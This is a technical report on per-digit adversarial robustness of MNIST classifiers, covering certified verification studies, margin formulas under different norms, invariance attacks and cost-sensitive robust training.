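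The baseline network is a more favourable case because its training directly improved the relaxed bounds. Some of the uncertified 8s are probably safe, but it seems unlikely that five out of six are. Running a complete verifier, or at least a strong attack, on the 217 uncertified 8s and the 36 uncertified 0s would show how many are safe.

### Finding each image's critical perturbation

In their per-class study, Bosman and colleagues used a complete verifier to search for each image's critical perturbation instead of testing a single budget. They randomly drew 100 test images and 100 training images of each digit and ran them through three fully connected networks, all trained on clean images. Removing misclassified images left between 83 and 100 test images per digit for each network. They call the resulting collection of critical perturbations a robustness distribution.

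The search uses ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.8, in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proves an image safe at 0.041 and finds an adversarial image at 0.043, the critical perturbation lies between these values and the search records 0.041. Bosman and colleagues test two budgets at once, one third and two thirds of the way through the range, whereas an ordinary binary search tests only the midpoint. An adversarial image at the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so the search can cancel the larger query and continue below the smaller budget. A proof of safety at the larger budget also covers the smaller one.

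Running two queries at once shortens the search because nobody knows in advance how long a query will take. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, compared this method with running one query at a time on twelve fully connected MNIST networks, using a grid that ended at 0.4. The search took an average of 9,781 seconds per image with one query at a time and 6,717 seconds, or nearly two hours, with two, although running two used more processor time in total. The long running time probably explains why the per-class study stopped at 100 images per digit.

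Each query had a limit of one hour. When queries between the highest proven budget and the lowest broken one ran out of time or memory, the search recorded the proven budget, which may be too low. Bosman and colleagues say that time-outs and memory errors affected about 2% of cases in the per-class study. In their journal article, they report that such failures made the answer less exact for 19% of test images on one of the same networks, mnist_relu_4_1024. But the average distance between these two budgets was only 0.003, barely more than one step of the grid, and the mean critical perturbation for that network was 0.068. Unresolved queries are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between its digits.

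### How many digits differ

Bosman and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level to compare the distributions for all 45 pairs of digits in each network. Most pairs differ significantly but some do not, so their conclusion that different digits have significantly different distributions doesn't hold for every pair. The table counts the pairs using the values they print for test images.

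| Network | Lowest and highest clean accuracy | Pairs that differ at 5% | Pairs with a value below 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 96.8% (4 and 9), 99.0% (0) | 33 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 95.9% (9), 99.1% (1) | 38 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| mnist_relu_4_1024 | 82.9% (8), 99.7% (1) | 36 of 45 | 26 of 45 |

Running 45 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average if all ten digits had the same distribution. The tests are not corrected for this. The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0011. The last column counts only pairs whose p-value rounds to 0.000, so all of them pass. They make up more than half of the pairs in each network, which is too many for chance to explain.

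The test detects any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread, so it doesn't show which digit is weaker. Failing to find a difference is also only weak evidence that the distributions are the same, because there are fewer than 100 images in each group.

Misclassified images are a bigger difficulty, at least for mnist_relu_4_1024. The comparison leaves them out, and this network misclassified 17 of the 100 sampled 8s but none of the 1s. The remaining 83 are the 8s that are easier for it to classify. Suppose that 90% of the correctly classified images of each digit withstand a given perturbation budget. The two distributions are equal at that budget, but robust accuracy over all the images is 90% for the 1s and 75% for the 8s. Leaving out the errors is reasonable for comparing margins alone, but it overstates the share of 8s that the network will classify correctly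 under attack.

The other two networks are a cleaner test, because clean accuracy varies by no more than 3.2 points between their digits, and the differences in robustness remain. (The overall test accuracies in the study's table, 99.6% for mnist-net and 99.0% for mnist-net_256x4, must be wrong, since the accuracies for single digits average 97.8% and 97.6%. This doesn't affect the critical perturbations.)

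Training images are not a safe substitute for test images in studies of individual digits. The journal article compared about 100 training images with about 100 test images and found no significant difference for any of the twelve networks. The per-class study compared about 1,000 of each and found a difference for mnist-net. Within individual digits, the printed values show a difference in eight of 30 cases, where chance would produce one or two.

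### The same digit in different networks

Bosman and colleagues also compared each digit's distribution between networks. All 30 comparisons on test images are significant at the 5% level, with the largest p-value (0.045) for the 4s in mnist-net and mnist_relu_4_1024. These tests alone don't show that the order of the digits changes, because they would also be significant if one network were more robust on every digit. The stronger finding is that one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit.

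Which digits have similar margins varies by network, which also suggests that handwriting alone does not determine the margins. The 1s and 3s have clearly different distributions in mnist-net and mnist-net_256x4, but the test detects no difference between them in mnist_relu_4_1024 (p = 0.064). It also detects no difference between the 2s and 4s in mnist-net (p = 0.909) or mnist_relu_4_1024 (p = 0.489), but they differ in mnist-net_256x4 (p = 0.001). Only two pairs, 2 with 5 and 5 with 6, show no difference in any of the three networks.

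However, these results come from only three networks, which Bosman and colleagues chose for their high critical perturbations. One had the highest median on training images, one the highest minimum on training images and one the highest minimum on test images. In the journal article, they ranked the test images by critical perturbation for each of twelve networks and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of networks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.39, but two pairs among the three chosen networks were well below it. The correlation was 0.13 for mnist-net and mnist_relu_4_1024, the lowest of any pair, and 0.14 for mnist-net_256x4 and mnist_relu_4_1024. The order of the digits may therefore be more consistent across other networks than across these three.

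The average correlation was higher on training images, at 0.55, and networks with similar architectures tended to agree more. So an image's robustness depends partly on the image and partly on the network. For the same starting image, the adversarial examples that the verifier found often had different wrong labels in different networks.

The choice of budget can change which whole network looks better, as the crossing curves in the first section showed. The robust accuracies given there for mnist-net and mnist_relu_4_1024 must leave out misclassified images. The second network read only 935 of its 1,000 test images correctly, so it can't have had a robust accuracy of 93.9% over all of them. Counting the errors, and assuming that the published figures are for test images, gives these values:

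| ε | mnist-net | mnist_relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 92.4% | 87.8% |
| 0.04 | 39.4% | 67.2% |

The order still reverses, but mnist-net's lead at ε = 0.012 grows from 0.9 to 4.6 points. The journal article reports the same reversal on training images, where mnist-net led 100% to 93% at the smaller budget and trailed 49% to 66% at the larger one.

### Turning a 9 into each other digit

The results so far come from searches for any misclassification. Bosman and colleagues also measured how large a change it takes to make a network classify a 9 as each of the other nine digits. They chose 9s because Zhang and Evans's results varied most between targets for that digit. They tested only one source class this way because checking 200 images against nine targets in three networks takes up to 5,400 searches.

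On test images, the distributions differ at the 5% level for 33 of the 36 pairs of targets in mnist_relu_4_1024, 30 in mnist-net_256x4 and 29 in mnist-net. The statistical test assumes two independent samples, but here both samples contain the same 9s. That usually makes the test too cautious, so the number of real differences may be higher.

In every network, the distribution for 1 as a target differs from those for all eight other targets. The others group differently from one network to the next. In mnist_relu_4_1024, turning a 9 into a 4 takes changes similar to those for turning it into an 8. In mnist-net, the test finds no significant difference between 4 and 0, 3 or 7 as targets. This is surprising, since 4 was the most common wrong label for attacked 9s in Zheng and colleagues' network and a weak point in Zhang and Evans's. On training images, the difference between 4 and 0 is significant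 (0.015), so the lack of one here may be due to the sample.

For 6 as the target, the critical perturbations in mnist-net spread over a much wider range than in mnist_relu_4_1024 and seem to form three clusters. This has no explanation yet. One possibility is that some ways of writing a 9 are much easier to turn into a 6 than others. Sorting the images by cluster and looking at them would be a first step toward checking this.

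### The shape of a robustness distribution

If the critical perturbations of a digit followed a known formula, a researcher could estimate its whole degradation curve from a small sample. The journal article proposes the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. For 11 of the twelve conventionally trained networks, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject it. With median m and spread σ (the standard deviation of the logarithms), the share of correctly classified images that withstand a budget ε would be

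$$S(\epsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln m - \ln \epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two digits with different medians and the same spread would then have curves that never cross, and two digits with different spreads would have curves that cross exactly once. For example, a digit with m = 0.04 and σ = 0.3 starts out stronger than one with m = 0.06 and σ = 0.8, but falls behind at ε = 0.031, where 79% of the images of each are still safe.

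The evidence for this formula is thin. Each test used about 100 images, and the researchers fitted the curve to those same images, which makes the test less likely to reject it. When they took 400 other training images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples, but a larger sample also makes it easier to detect that a formula is only roughly right. The per-class results suggest why this formula might be only roughly right, since a mixture of ten digits with different medians and spreads isn't log-normal in general, even if each digit is. The sample in the journal article has only about ten images of each digit, too few to fit the digits separately. It also consists of the first 100 images in each file, and the easier images in the test file come first.

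### Larger networks and traffic signs

The networks with the clearest gaps between classes under attack were convolutional and adversarially trained, and both properties make complete verification difficult. For one convolutional MNIST network trained with PGD, the journal article reports unresolved queries around the critical perturbation of every test image. The upper and lower bounds were 0.036 apart on average, compared with 0.003 for mnist_relu_4_1024. Bounds that far apart would make it hard to separate two digits whose typical margins differ by 0.02.

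In the per-class study, Bosman and colleagues said they were extending it to German traffic signs, where some confusions are much more dangerous than others. The journal article includes networks trained on these signs but treats all the classes together. Its sample of 100 test images covers 42 classes, so each sign has only two or three images. For the convolutional sign networks, the average distance between the bounds ranged from 0.013 to 0.048, and the article concludes that complete verification takes too much computation to give dependable distributions for this dataset. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues have since proposed another measure of robustness, but the class-by-class study of traffic signs does not seem to have appeared.

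*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) also makes certified comparisons between classes. It breaks down the GREAT Score, an existing certified score for a whole network, into a robustness profile for each class, then measures the inequality between classes with four metrics from welfare economics. Its stated aim is to avoid both computationally intensive attacks and a single overall score that hides the weaker classes.

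## How digit shape and the distance measure set the margin

The LeNet attack and the certified results differ on digit 8, and the two studies measured changes to the images in different norms. For a linear classifier, which scores each digit with a weighted sum of the pixels, a formula gives the margin in any norm. It shows that which of two digits has the larger margin can depend on the norm, and it helps identify which features of a digit's shape could matter.

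### The margin of a linear classifier

Let $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ be the score for digit k, with one weight for each pixel. An image of digit y leads a rival digit t by $f_y(x) - f_t(x)$. A change Δ to the image alters this lead by $(w_y - w_t) \cdot \Delta$, so only the difference between the two sets of weights matters. The attacker's best move depends on the norm:

- In ℓ∞, the attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight difference. The lead falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is their ℓ1 norm.
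- In ℓ2, the attacker moves straight against the vector of weight differences. The lead falls by ε times the Euclidean length of that vector.

The image reaches the boundary when the fall equals the lead. Its margin is therefore

$$r(x) = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_t(x)}{\|w_y - w_t\|_*}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for a budget in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 for a budget in ℓ2. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves the ℓ2 case and takes the minimum over rivals in the same way.

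The nearest rival isn't always the digit with the second-highest score. Suppose the top-scoring digit leads one rival by 1, with a dual norm of 10, and another by 2, with a dual norm of 40. Dividing each lead by its dual norm puts the first boundary 0.10 away and the second 0.05 away. Multiplying all weights and biases by ten makes every lead ten times larger but leaves every margin the same, so a large lead doesn't guarantee a large margin. Some papers use "margin" for the lead itself. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) avoids confusion by calling the lead the logit margin (logits are the scores before conversion to probabilities).

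### Two digits that swap places

Take one image each of two digits, A and B, with these invented values for the nearest rival:

| | Lead | ℓ1 norm of the weight difference | ℓ2 norm of the weight difference | Margin in ℓ∞ | Margin in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| B | 6 | 75 | 3 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

A is more robust in ℓ∞ and B is more robust in ℓ2. These norms would arise if A's lead depended on 256 pixels with a weight difference of about 0.16 each, and B's lead on 625 pixels with 0.12 each. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by the full allowed amount, so B is more vulnerable because its lead depends on more pixels. Under an ℓ2 limit, changing more pixels means changing each one less, and B's larger lead then makes it more robust. B is also more robust if the attacker may change only a few pixels but can change them completely, because reaching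 the boundary takes about 50 pixels for B and 26 for A.

When the same rival class is nearest in both norms, an image's ℓ2 margin divided by its ℓ∞ margin equals the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference divided by its ℓ2 norm. For 784 pixels, this ratio can range from 1 (all the weight on one pixel) to 28 (equal weight on every pixel). This range is wide enough that the digit with the larger ℓ2 margin can have the smaller ℓ∞ margin.

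Changing the distance measure can reverse which of two networks is more robust. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports results for two MNIST networks trained with PGD, one against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 and the other against ℓ2 changes of 2. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, the first had a robust accuracy of 92% and the second 1%. When the attacker could change any 25 pixels, the first had 0% and the second 40%. The paper doesn't break these results down by digit, so they only suggest that the distance measure could also reverse a ranking of digits.

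### From the shape of a digit to its weights

A linear classifier's weights can come almost directly from the digits' shapes. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between two classes, to separate 3s from 7s. Its weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7.

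Suppose the weights equal this difference exactly and the boundary lies halfway between the two average images. If the averages differ by an amount $a$ at $n$ pixels and are equal elsewhere, the formula gives each average image a margin of $a\sqrt{n}/2$ in ℓ2 and $a/2$ in ℓ∞. With $a = 0.6$, the margins are 1.5 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞ when 25 pixels differ, and 3.0 and 0.3 when 100 pixels differ. A longer distinguishing stroke therefore increases the ℓ2 margin but not the ℓ∞ margin, which depends only on how much each of those pixels differs.

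However, training can outweigh the effect of digit shape. Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. With a strong penalty, the weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the difference between the class averages. With a weak penalty, they pointed about 83 degrees away from it, and a typical 3 lay closer to the boundary. Test accuracy was best at a setting in between. All these experiments used the same handwritten digits, so the margins of the 3s depended partly on training.

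The position of the boundary matters as well as its direction. Moving a flat boundary towards the 3s reduces every 3's margin and increases every 7's by the same amount. Tanay and Griffin point out that such a shift can make adversarial examples strong for one class at a time. Two similar digits can therefore differ in robustness, and their similarity alone doesn't determine which is weaker.

### From linear classifiers to networks

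A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but its scores change almost linearly for small changes to the image. Replacing $w_y - w_t$ with the gradient of the lead turns the formula into an estimate of the network's margin. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact if no permitted change of that size switches a unit on or off.

The estimate fails when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. If the lead is 4 and the gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 40, the predicted ℓ∞ margin is 0.10. But if the norm rises to 80 once each pixel has moved by 0.04, the first 0.04 cuts the lead by 1.6 and another 0.03 removes the remaining 2.4, so the true margin is 0.07. Dividing the lead by the steepest slope anywhere nearby gives a guaranteed minimum margin, here 4/80 = 0.05. That steepest slope is the Lipschitz constant of the lead, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin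 Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the same guarantee for ℓ2 changes. If the slope changes more around the 8s than around the 0s, gradients taken at the original images may rank the two digits' margins in the wrong order.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far real boundaries are from flat, mainly on CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the direction in which the boundary was nearest, then repeated the search at right angles to all the directions already found. If the boundaries with the nine rival classes were all flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions. They found 50 for every image. They also found boundaries that, at the same point, curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

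Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter as well as more distant, and the training method affected curvature far more than the architecture did. Control experiments on MNIST gave consistent results. The linear formula should therefore be more accurate for adversarially trained networks than for undefended ones.

### Why random noise does less harm

Suppose random noise adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to each pixel, and the image lies at an ℓ2 distance r from a flat boundary. Noise parallel to the boundary has no effect. The part perpendicular to it is a weighted sum of 784 independent values, and because the squares of the weights add up to 1, this sum also has standard deviation σ. The noise crosses the boundary with probability

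$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

For image A, with an ℓ2 margin of 1.6, noise with σ = 0.1 has a total length of about 2.8, well over the margin. Yet the probability of an error is Φ(−16), which is less than $10^{-50}$. Even at σ = 0.5, where the noise is about 14 long, the probability is only 0.07%. An attacker could cause the error every time with a change just over 1.6 long. Tanay and Griffin explain the difference in words: in many dimensions, a random change is very unlikely to point towards the boundary. (The calculation ignores the limits on pixel values and all rivals except the nearest, and a curved boundary would change the probability.)

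The formula uses only the ℓ2 margin, so Gaussian noise should rank digits by their ℓ2 margins, whatever norm the attacker uses. At σ = 0.5, the noise causes errors on A about 20 times as often as on B (0.07% against 0.003%), although an ℓ∞ attack breaks B first. If a digit were robust to noise but weak under ℓ∞ PGD, the difference in norm alone might explain the disagreement, so a random-noise control for digits should include an ℓ2 attack.

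### Closeness to a rival digit

Networks under attack often mistake 4s for 9s and 3s for 5s, so it is natural to blame resemblance. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether distances between classes predict which wrong labels an attack produces. They measured the distance between each pair of classes in four ways:

- between the centres of the classes on a two-dimensional map of the images
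- between the average images, in Euclidean distance
- between the average images, with an adjustment for the angle between them
- by "hopping distance", the number of steps from one neighbouring image to the next that it takes to get from one class to the other.

Hopping distance worked best. They treated nearby classes as likelier wrong labels, added up the likelihoods over all true classes and predicted the k classes that an FGSM attack would produce most often. With k = 4, which they found best, the accuracy of the predictions varied greatly between datasets:

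| Dataset | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | One hidden layer | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet model | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 99.9% |

Accuracy here seems to mean the share of misread images whose wrong label is among the four predicted classes. If so, choosing four of the ten classes at random would score about 40%, and the MNIST result is not much better. Pan and colleagues found that each digit had its own set of wrong labels and that almost every digit was a likely target. The MNIST classes were also clearly separate on their two-dimensional map, while the CIFAR-10 classes overlapped.

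This is weak evidence against resemblance as a cause. The distance between two classes is an average, but each image's margin depends on how close that image is to its nearest boundary. A 4 with a nearly closed top may be close to the 9s while an open 4 is not, and the class distance would not show this. The predictions also concern target classes, not which source digits fail first.

A direct test would compare each digit's robust accuracy with its distance to the nearest other digit. Pan and colleagues computed a matrix of class distances that could provide those distances, but they don't print it.

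### Spread of writing styles

People write some digits in more ways than others, and a more varied class may have more images near a boundary. This happens only if the variation moves images toward the boundary, and a digit's slant, for example, could vary widely without bringing it closer to another digit.

Consider two digits whose average images both lie at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from a flat boundary, with individual distances that follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation is 0.5 for one digit and 1.5 for the other. Almost all images of the first digit and 97.7% of the second are correct when clean. At ε = 2, the first still has a robust accuracy of 97.7%, but the second has fallen to 75%. (This holds the boundary fixed, but training may place it closer to one digit than to the other.)

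Published measurements of spread for each MNIST digit are hard to find, and the ℓ∞ norm, which most MNIST experiments use, would be a poor way to measure it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports an ℓ∞ distance of 1.0 between MNIST images of the same digit, the largest possible value. Two people's 3s will nearly always have at least one pixel that is fully inked in one image and blank in the other. By this measure, every digit would appear equally varied. A useful comparison would need ℓ2 distances or, better, the variation in each digit's lead over the closest other digit.

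### Ink and room to change pixels

The amount of ink is not a separate term in the margin formula, so it can affect the margin only through the weights or the limits on pixel values.

Tramèr and colleagues note in a footnote that the number of pixels above half brightness is fairly predictive of the digit 8 in MNIST, and that this feature resists ℓ∞ noise of 0.4. It does so because most pixels are close to 0 or 1, as a histogram in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows, and changing such a pixel by 0.4 doesn't move it across one half. A network that counted bright pixels could therefore use them to recognise 8s robustly under ℓ∞ noise. But 8s are weak in the certified ℓ∞ result, so either the networks don't rely on such a count or it isn't enough to separate 8s from other digits with a lot of ink.

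Room to change pixels probably matters more. The linear formula lets every pixel move in the direction that harms the classifier, but a blank pixel can't get darker and a fully inked one can't get brighter. With these limits, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the lead by at most

$$\sum_i |v_i| \, \min(\epsilon, m_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the weight difference at pixel i and $m_i$ is how far that pixel can move in the harmful direction. On MNIST, $m_i$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so many pixels are of no use to the attacker. Suppose a third of image B's total weight difference of 75 is on pixels that can't move the harmful way, and none of A's is. B's ℓ∞ margin rises from 0.08 to 6/50 = 0.12 and overtakes A's.

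An attacker can also exploit the blank area around a digit. Tanay and Griffin found that when they rescaled each pixel by its own variation before training a classifier on 3s and 7s, a few pixels at the edge of the image dominated the weights. An attacker could then change the classifier's answer by altering pixels outside the digit. The classifier's test error was 1.2%, so this weakness did not show in its accuracy on clean images. It came from how the data was prepared rather than from the shapes of the digits.

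### Why 8s look strong in one study and weak in another

The 8s were hard to attack on the LeNet but had a high certified error, 22%, on Zhang and Evans's network. Digit B shows that both results could be true of the same 8s. When a classification depends on many pixels, each with a small weight, it is hard to change by altering a few pixels a lot but easy to change by altering many pixels slightly. An 8 has long strokes and two loops, so its classification could well depend on many pixels.

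But the norm was only one of several differences between the studies:

| | LeNet attack | Certified network |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Brighten up to 112 pixels completely | Brighten or darken every pixel by up to 0.2 |
| Training | Clean images only | Training to improve the certified bounds |
| Method | Attack, which may miss errors | Relaxation, which may fail on safe images |
| Error that counts | One chosen wrong digit | Any wrong digit |

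Any of these could contribute. The restriction to brightening protects the loops of an 8, and loose bounds may exaggerate the weakness of 8s in the certified results. But 8s were also the weakest class in the SVHN house numbers under PGD, an attack that doesn't rely on such bounds, so loose bounds probably don't fully explain the weakness if handwritten and photographed 8s behave alike. The SVHN network had both adversarial training and an ℓ∞ budget, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of the norm from that of training.

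The norm is therefore only a possible cause. An experiment could isolate its effect by attacking the same network with ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, allowing both brightening and darkening each time. If changing the norm moved the 8s from the strong end of the ranking to the weak end, the norm would be enough to explain the conflict.

### Does any digit have to be fragile?

If some 4s and 9s were nearly identical, no classifier could be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked for such overlap by finding the closest images with different labels. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different digits is 0.737 within the MNIST training set, and 0.812 between a test image and a training image.

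They then prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust up to r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its assigned class doesn't change.

For the MNIST training images, r is 0.737/2, or about 0.37. It is based on the closest pair in the set, so it holds for every digit, including the 4s and 9s. Because r is larger than the common budget of 0.3, overlap between these images doesn't force any digit to be fragile. For SVHN, Yang and colleagues found a minimum distance of 0.094 after removing three duplicate or very noisy images, which gives an r of 0.047, also larger than the budget of 8/255 (0.031). The 35-point gap between the 1s and the 8s in SVHN must therefore have another cause,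 such as the training method or too few examples.

The proof that a robust classifier exists doesn't give a practical way to train one, because the classifier in the proof requires every image that belongs to each class. With only the training images to compare against, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* reports that this classifier labels 21.08% of MNIST test images correctly when distance is measured in ℓ∞. Yang and colleagues also caution that the distances they measured in the dataset don't guarantee separation for all the digits people might write.

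*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) instead calculates the lowest risk that any classifier could achieve on a given set of images. Its MNIST example uses 50 images each of 1, 4, 7 and 9, which include some of the most easily confused digits. The lowest possible risk rises with the budget, and the shape of the curve differs between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each curve covers all four digits together. Separate curves would show the budget at which, for example, a 4 and a 9 can be perturbed into the same image.

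### Changes that alter the true digit

So far, this report has called a classifier robust if its answer stays the same. An attacker with a large enough budget can turn a 3 into something people read as a 5, and a classifier that still answers 3 is then wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance attack and show an example that changes only 20 pixels.

Their algorithm starts from a test image and looks for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing. For ℓ0, it groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies over only the clusters needed to change the digit, for example from an 8 to a 3. For ℓ∞, it moves every pixel towards the other image as far as the budget permits. One of the researchers also edited images by hand. They then asked 40 people to label the results.

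| Attack | Images that changed digit for human readers |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they counted a success when at least 70% of the readers agreed on a new digit. But for the ℓ0 attack, their counts of changed, unchanged and undecided images add up to 107 out of 100. In the earlier version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues give the same headline figures, 55% for ℓ0 and 21% for the automatic ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, but report 48 and 14 successes under the 70% rule. The lower numbers are probably the right ones for that rule.

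Some perturbation budgets in digit studies are large enough to change the digit itself. The LeNet attack could alter up to 112 pixels, more than four times the average in the successful ℓ0 invariance attacks. Most people could still read the LeNet images because the attack wasn't designed to draw a new digit, but a network that withstood every change to 112 pixels would keep the original label on many images that had become a different digit.

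A correct proof of robustness doesn't avoid the problem, because it guarantees that the network will keep its answer even when the digit has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human readers on 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with them on 12%.

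These results are consistent with the minimum distance of 0.737 between images of different digits, because that distance is measured only between images in the dataset. MNIST images are centred and cleaned up, with nearly black and white pixels, and the altered images are greyer than any of them. An image can therefore be far from every 5 in the dataset and still close to something that people would read as a 5. This is a problem for rules that set the budget from the dataset alone. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) proposes testing random changes at half the minimum distance between classes, which on MNIST would be an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.37. A change of that size can't turn one MNIST image into another of a different digit, but it is more than enough to deliberately alter an image so that people read a different digit.

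The budget at which an attack can turn one digit into another also differs between digits. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs easier to convert than others and warn that one radius may not suit all the data, but they give no rates for individual pairs. At a budget of 0.3 or 0.4, part of a class gap could therefore come from attacks that turn a 4 into a real 9, with the network's answer of 9 counted as an error. Neither version of the study tested 0.2, the budget in Zhang and Evans's results, so it isn't known whether any of the uncertified 4s and 9s in those results could be converted in this way.

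## Training experiments on weak classes

MNIST digits are far enough apart for a single classifier to resist adversarial noise of up to 0.2 on all ten, but training may not produce such a classifier. Retraining on the same images tests how much of a digit's weakness comes from the data. If a new network is much more robust on that digit, the images alone can't have caused the weakness.

In 2018, Zhang and Evans changed the training objective for an MNIST classifier and cut the certified robust error of the 8s from 22.28% to 5.75% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The losses for the other nine digits are harder to establish.

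### Choosing which confusions to prevent

The method starts from a table of 90 costs, one for each pair of a source class s and a target class t. In the simplest version, the cost $C_{st}$ is 1 if the confusion matters and 0 if it doesn't. To protect the 8s, Zhang and Evans set the nine costs for 8s read as another digit to 1 and the other 81 to 0. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{s} \frac{1}{N_s} \sum_{i:\, y_i = s} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{t \neq s} C_{st}\, e^{-J_{st}(x_i)}\Big)$$

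The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered images of all ten digits. The second is the robustness penalty. $J_{st}(x_i)$ is the guaranteed minimum lead of digit s over digit t within the budget, computed with the convex relaxation described earlier. With a cost of 1, a pair adds 2.13 to the penalty at a guaranteed lead of −2 but only 0.13 at +2, so images that aren't yet certified have the most influence on training. $N_s$ is the number of images of digit s, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy.

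A pair with zero cost drops out of the second term, so when only the 8s have costs, the formula doesn't reward protecting a 3 or a 5.

Zhang and Evans chose α separately for each task. They considered only values that kept clean error below 4% and took the one with the lowest robust error on validation images, so clean accuracy stayed stable partly because of how they chose α. They chose α = 10 for digit 0 and α = 0.4 for digit 8.

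The baseline in this table is the network trained to certify all ten digits, which has a clean error of 3.39%. Each row shows a different retrained network.

| Confusions to prevent | Baseline robust error | Robust error after retraining | Clean error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| 6 read as 5 | 3.55% | 0.42% | 2.49% |
| 0 read as anything else | 3.67% | 0.92% | 3.48% |
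| 2 read as anything else | 14.34% | 3.68% | 2.91% |
| 8 read as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.37% |
| Any other digit read as 8 | 5.24% | 0.54% | 3.52% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% | 3.34% |
| Odd digits read as anything else | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.30% |
| Even digits read as anything else | 13.13% | 9.44% | 2.82% |

For the 8s, the number of uncertified test images fell from 217 (22.28%) to 56 (5.75%). Some of that improvement may come from tighter proofs, because the baseline's true robust error could be lower than 22.28%. But the retrained network's true robust error is at most 5.75%, so at least 94% of the test 8s withstand every change of up to 0.2. The shapes of the 8s therefore don't make a robust error near 22% unavoidable.

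Changing the costs without robust training doesn't have this effect. In another experiment, Zhang and Evans set costs that grew with the square of the difference between the two digits, as they might for someone forging a cheque. A network trained with these costs on clean images had an average cost of 0.016 on clean images, instead of 0.054, but its certified robust cost stayed at 85.197, the highest possible value. With certified training, the robust cost was 1.982 without these costs and 0.915 with them.

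### What the other digits lost

For the tasks in the table, Zhang and Evans report the robust error of the confusions they chose to prevent and the clean error over all ten digits, but not the certified error of the remaining digits. They do print shaded maps of all 90 digit pairs for two networks trained with graded costs, but discuss only the pairs that carry a cost.

The other digits could lose much of their certified protection without any sign of it in the clean error. Suppose training only added a constant c to the score for 8. Every 8's lead over its rivals would grow by c, and every other digit's lead over 8 would shrink by c. If most leads were larger than c, few clean answers would change, but many 3s and 5s would lose their certified protection against being read as an 8.

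Such a network would be worse at the opposite task of preventing other digits from being read as 8. Zhang and Evans cut that error too, from 5.24% to 0.54%, but with a different network. The results don't show whether one network can achieve both reductions.

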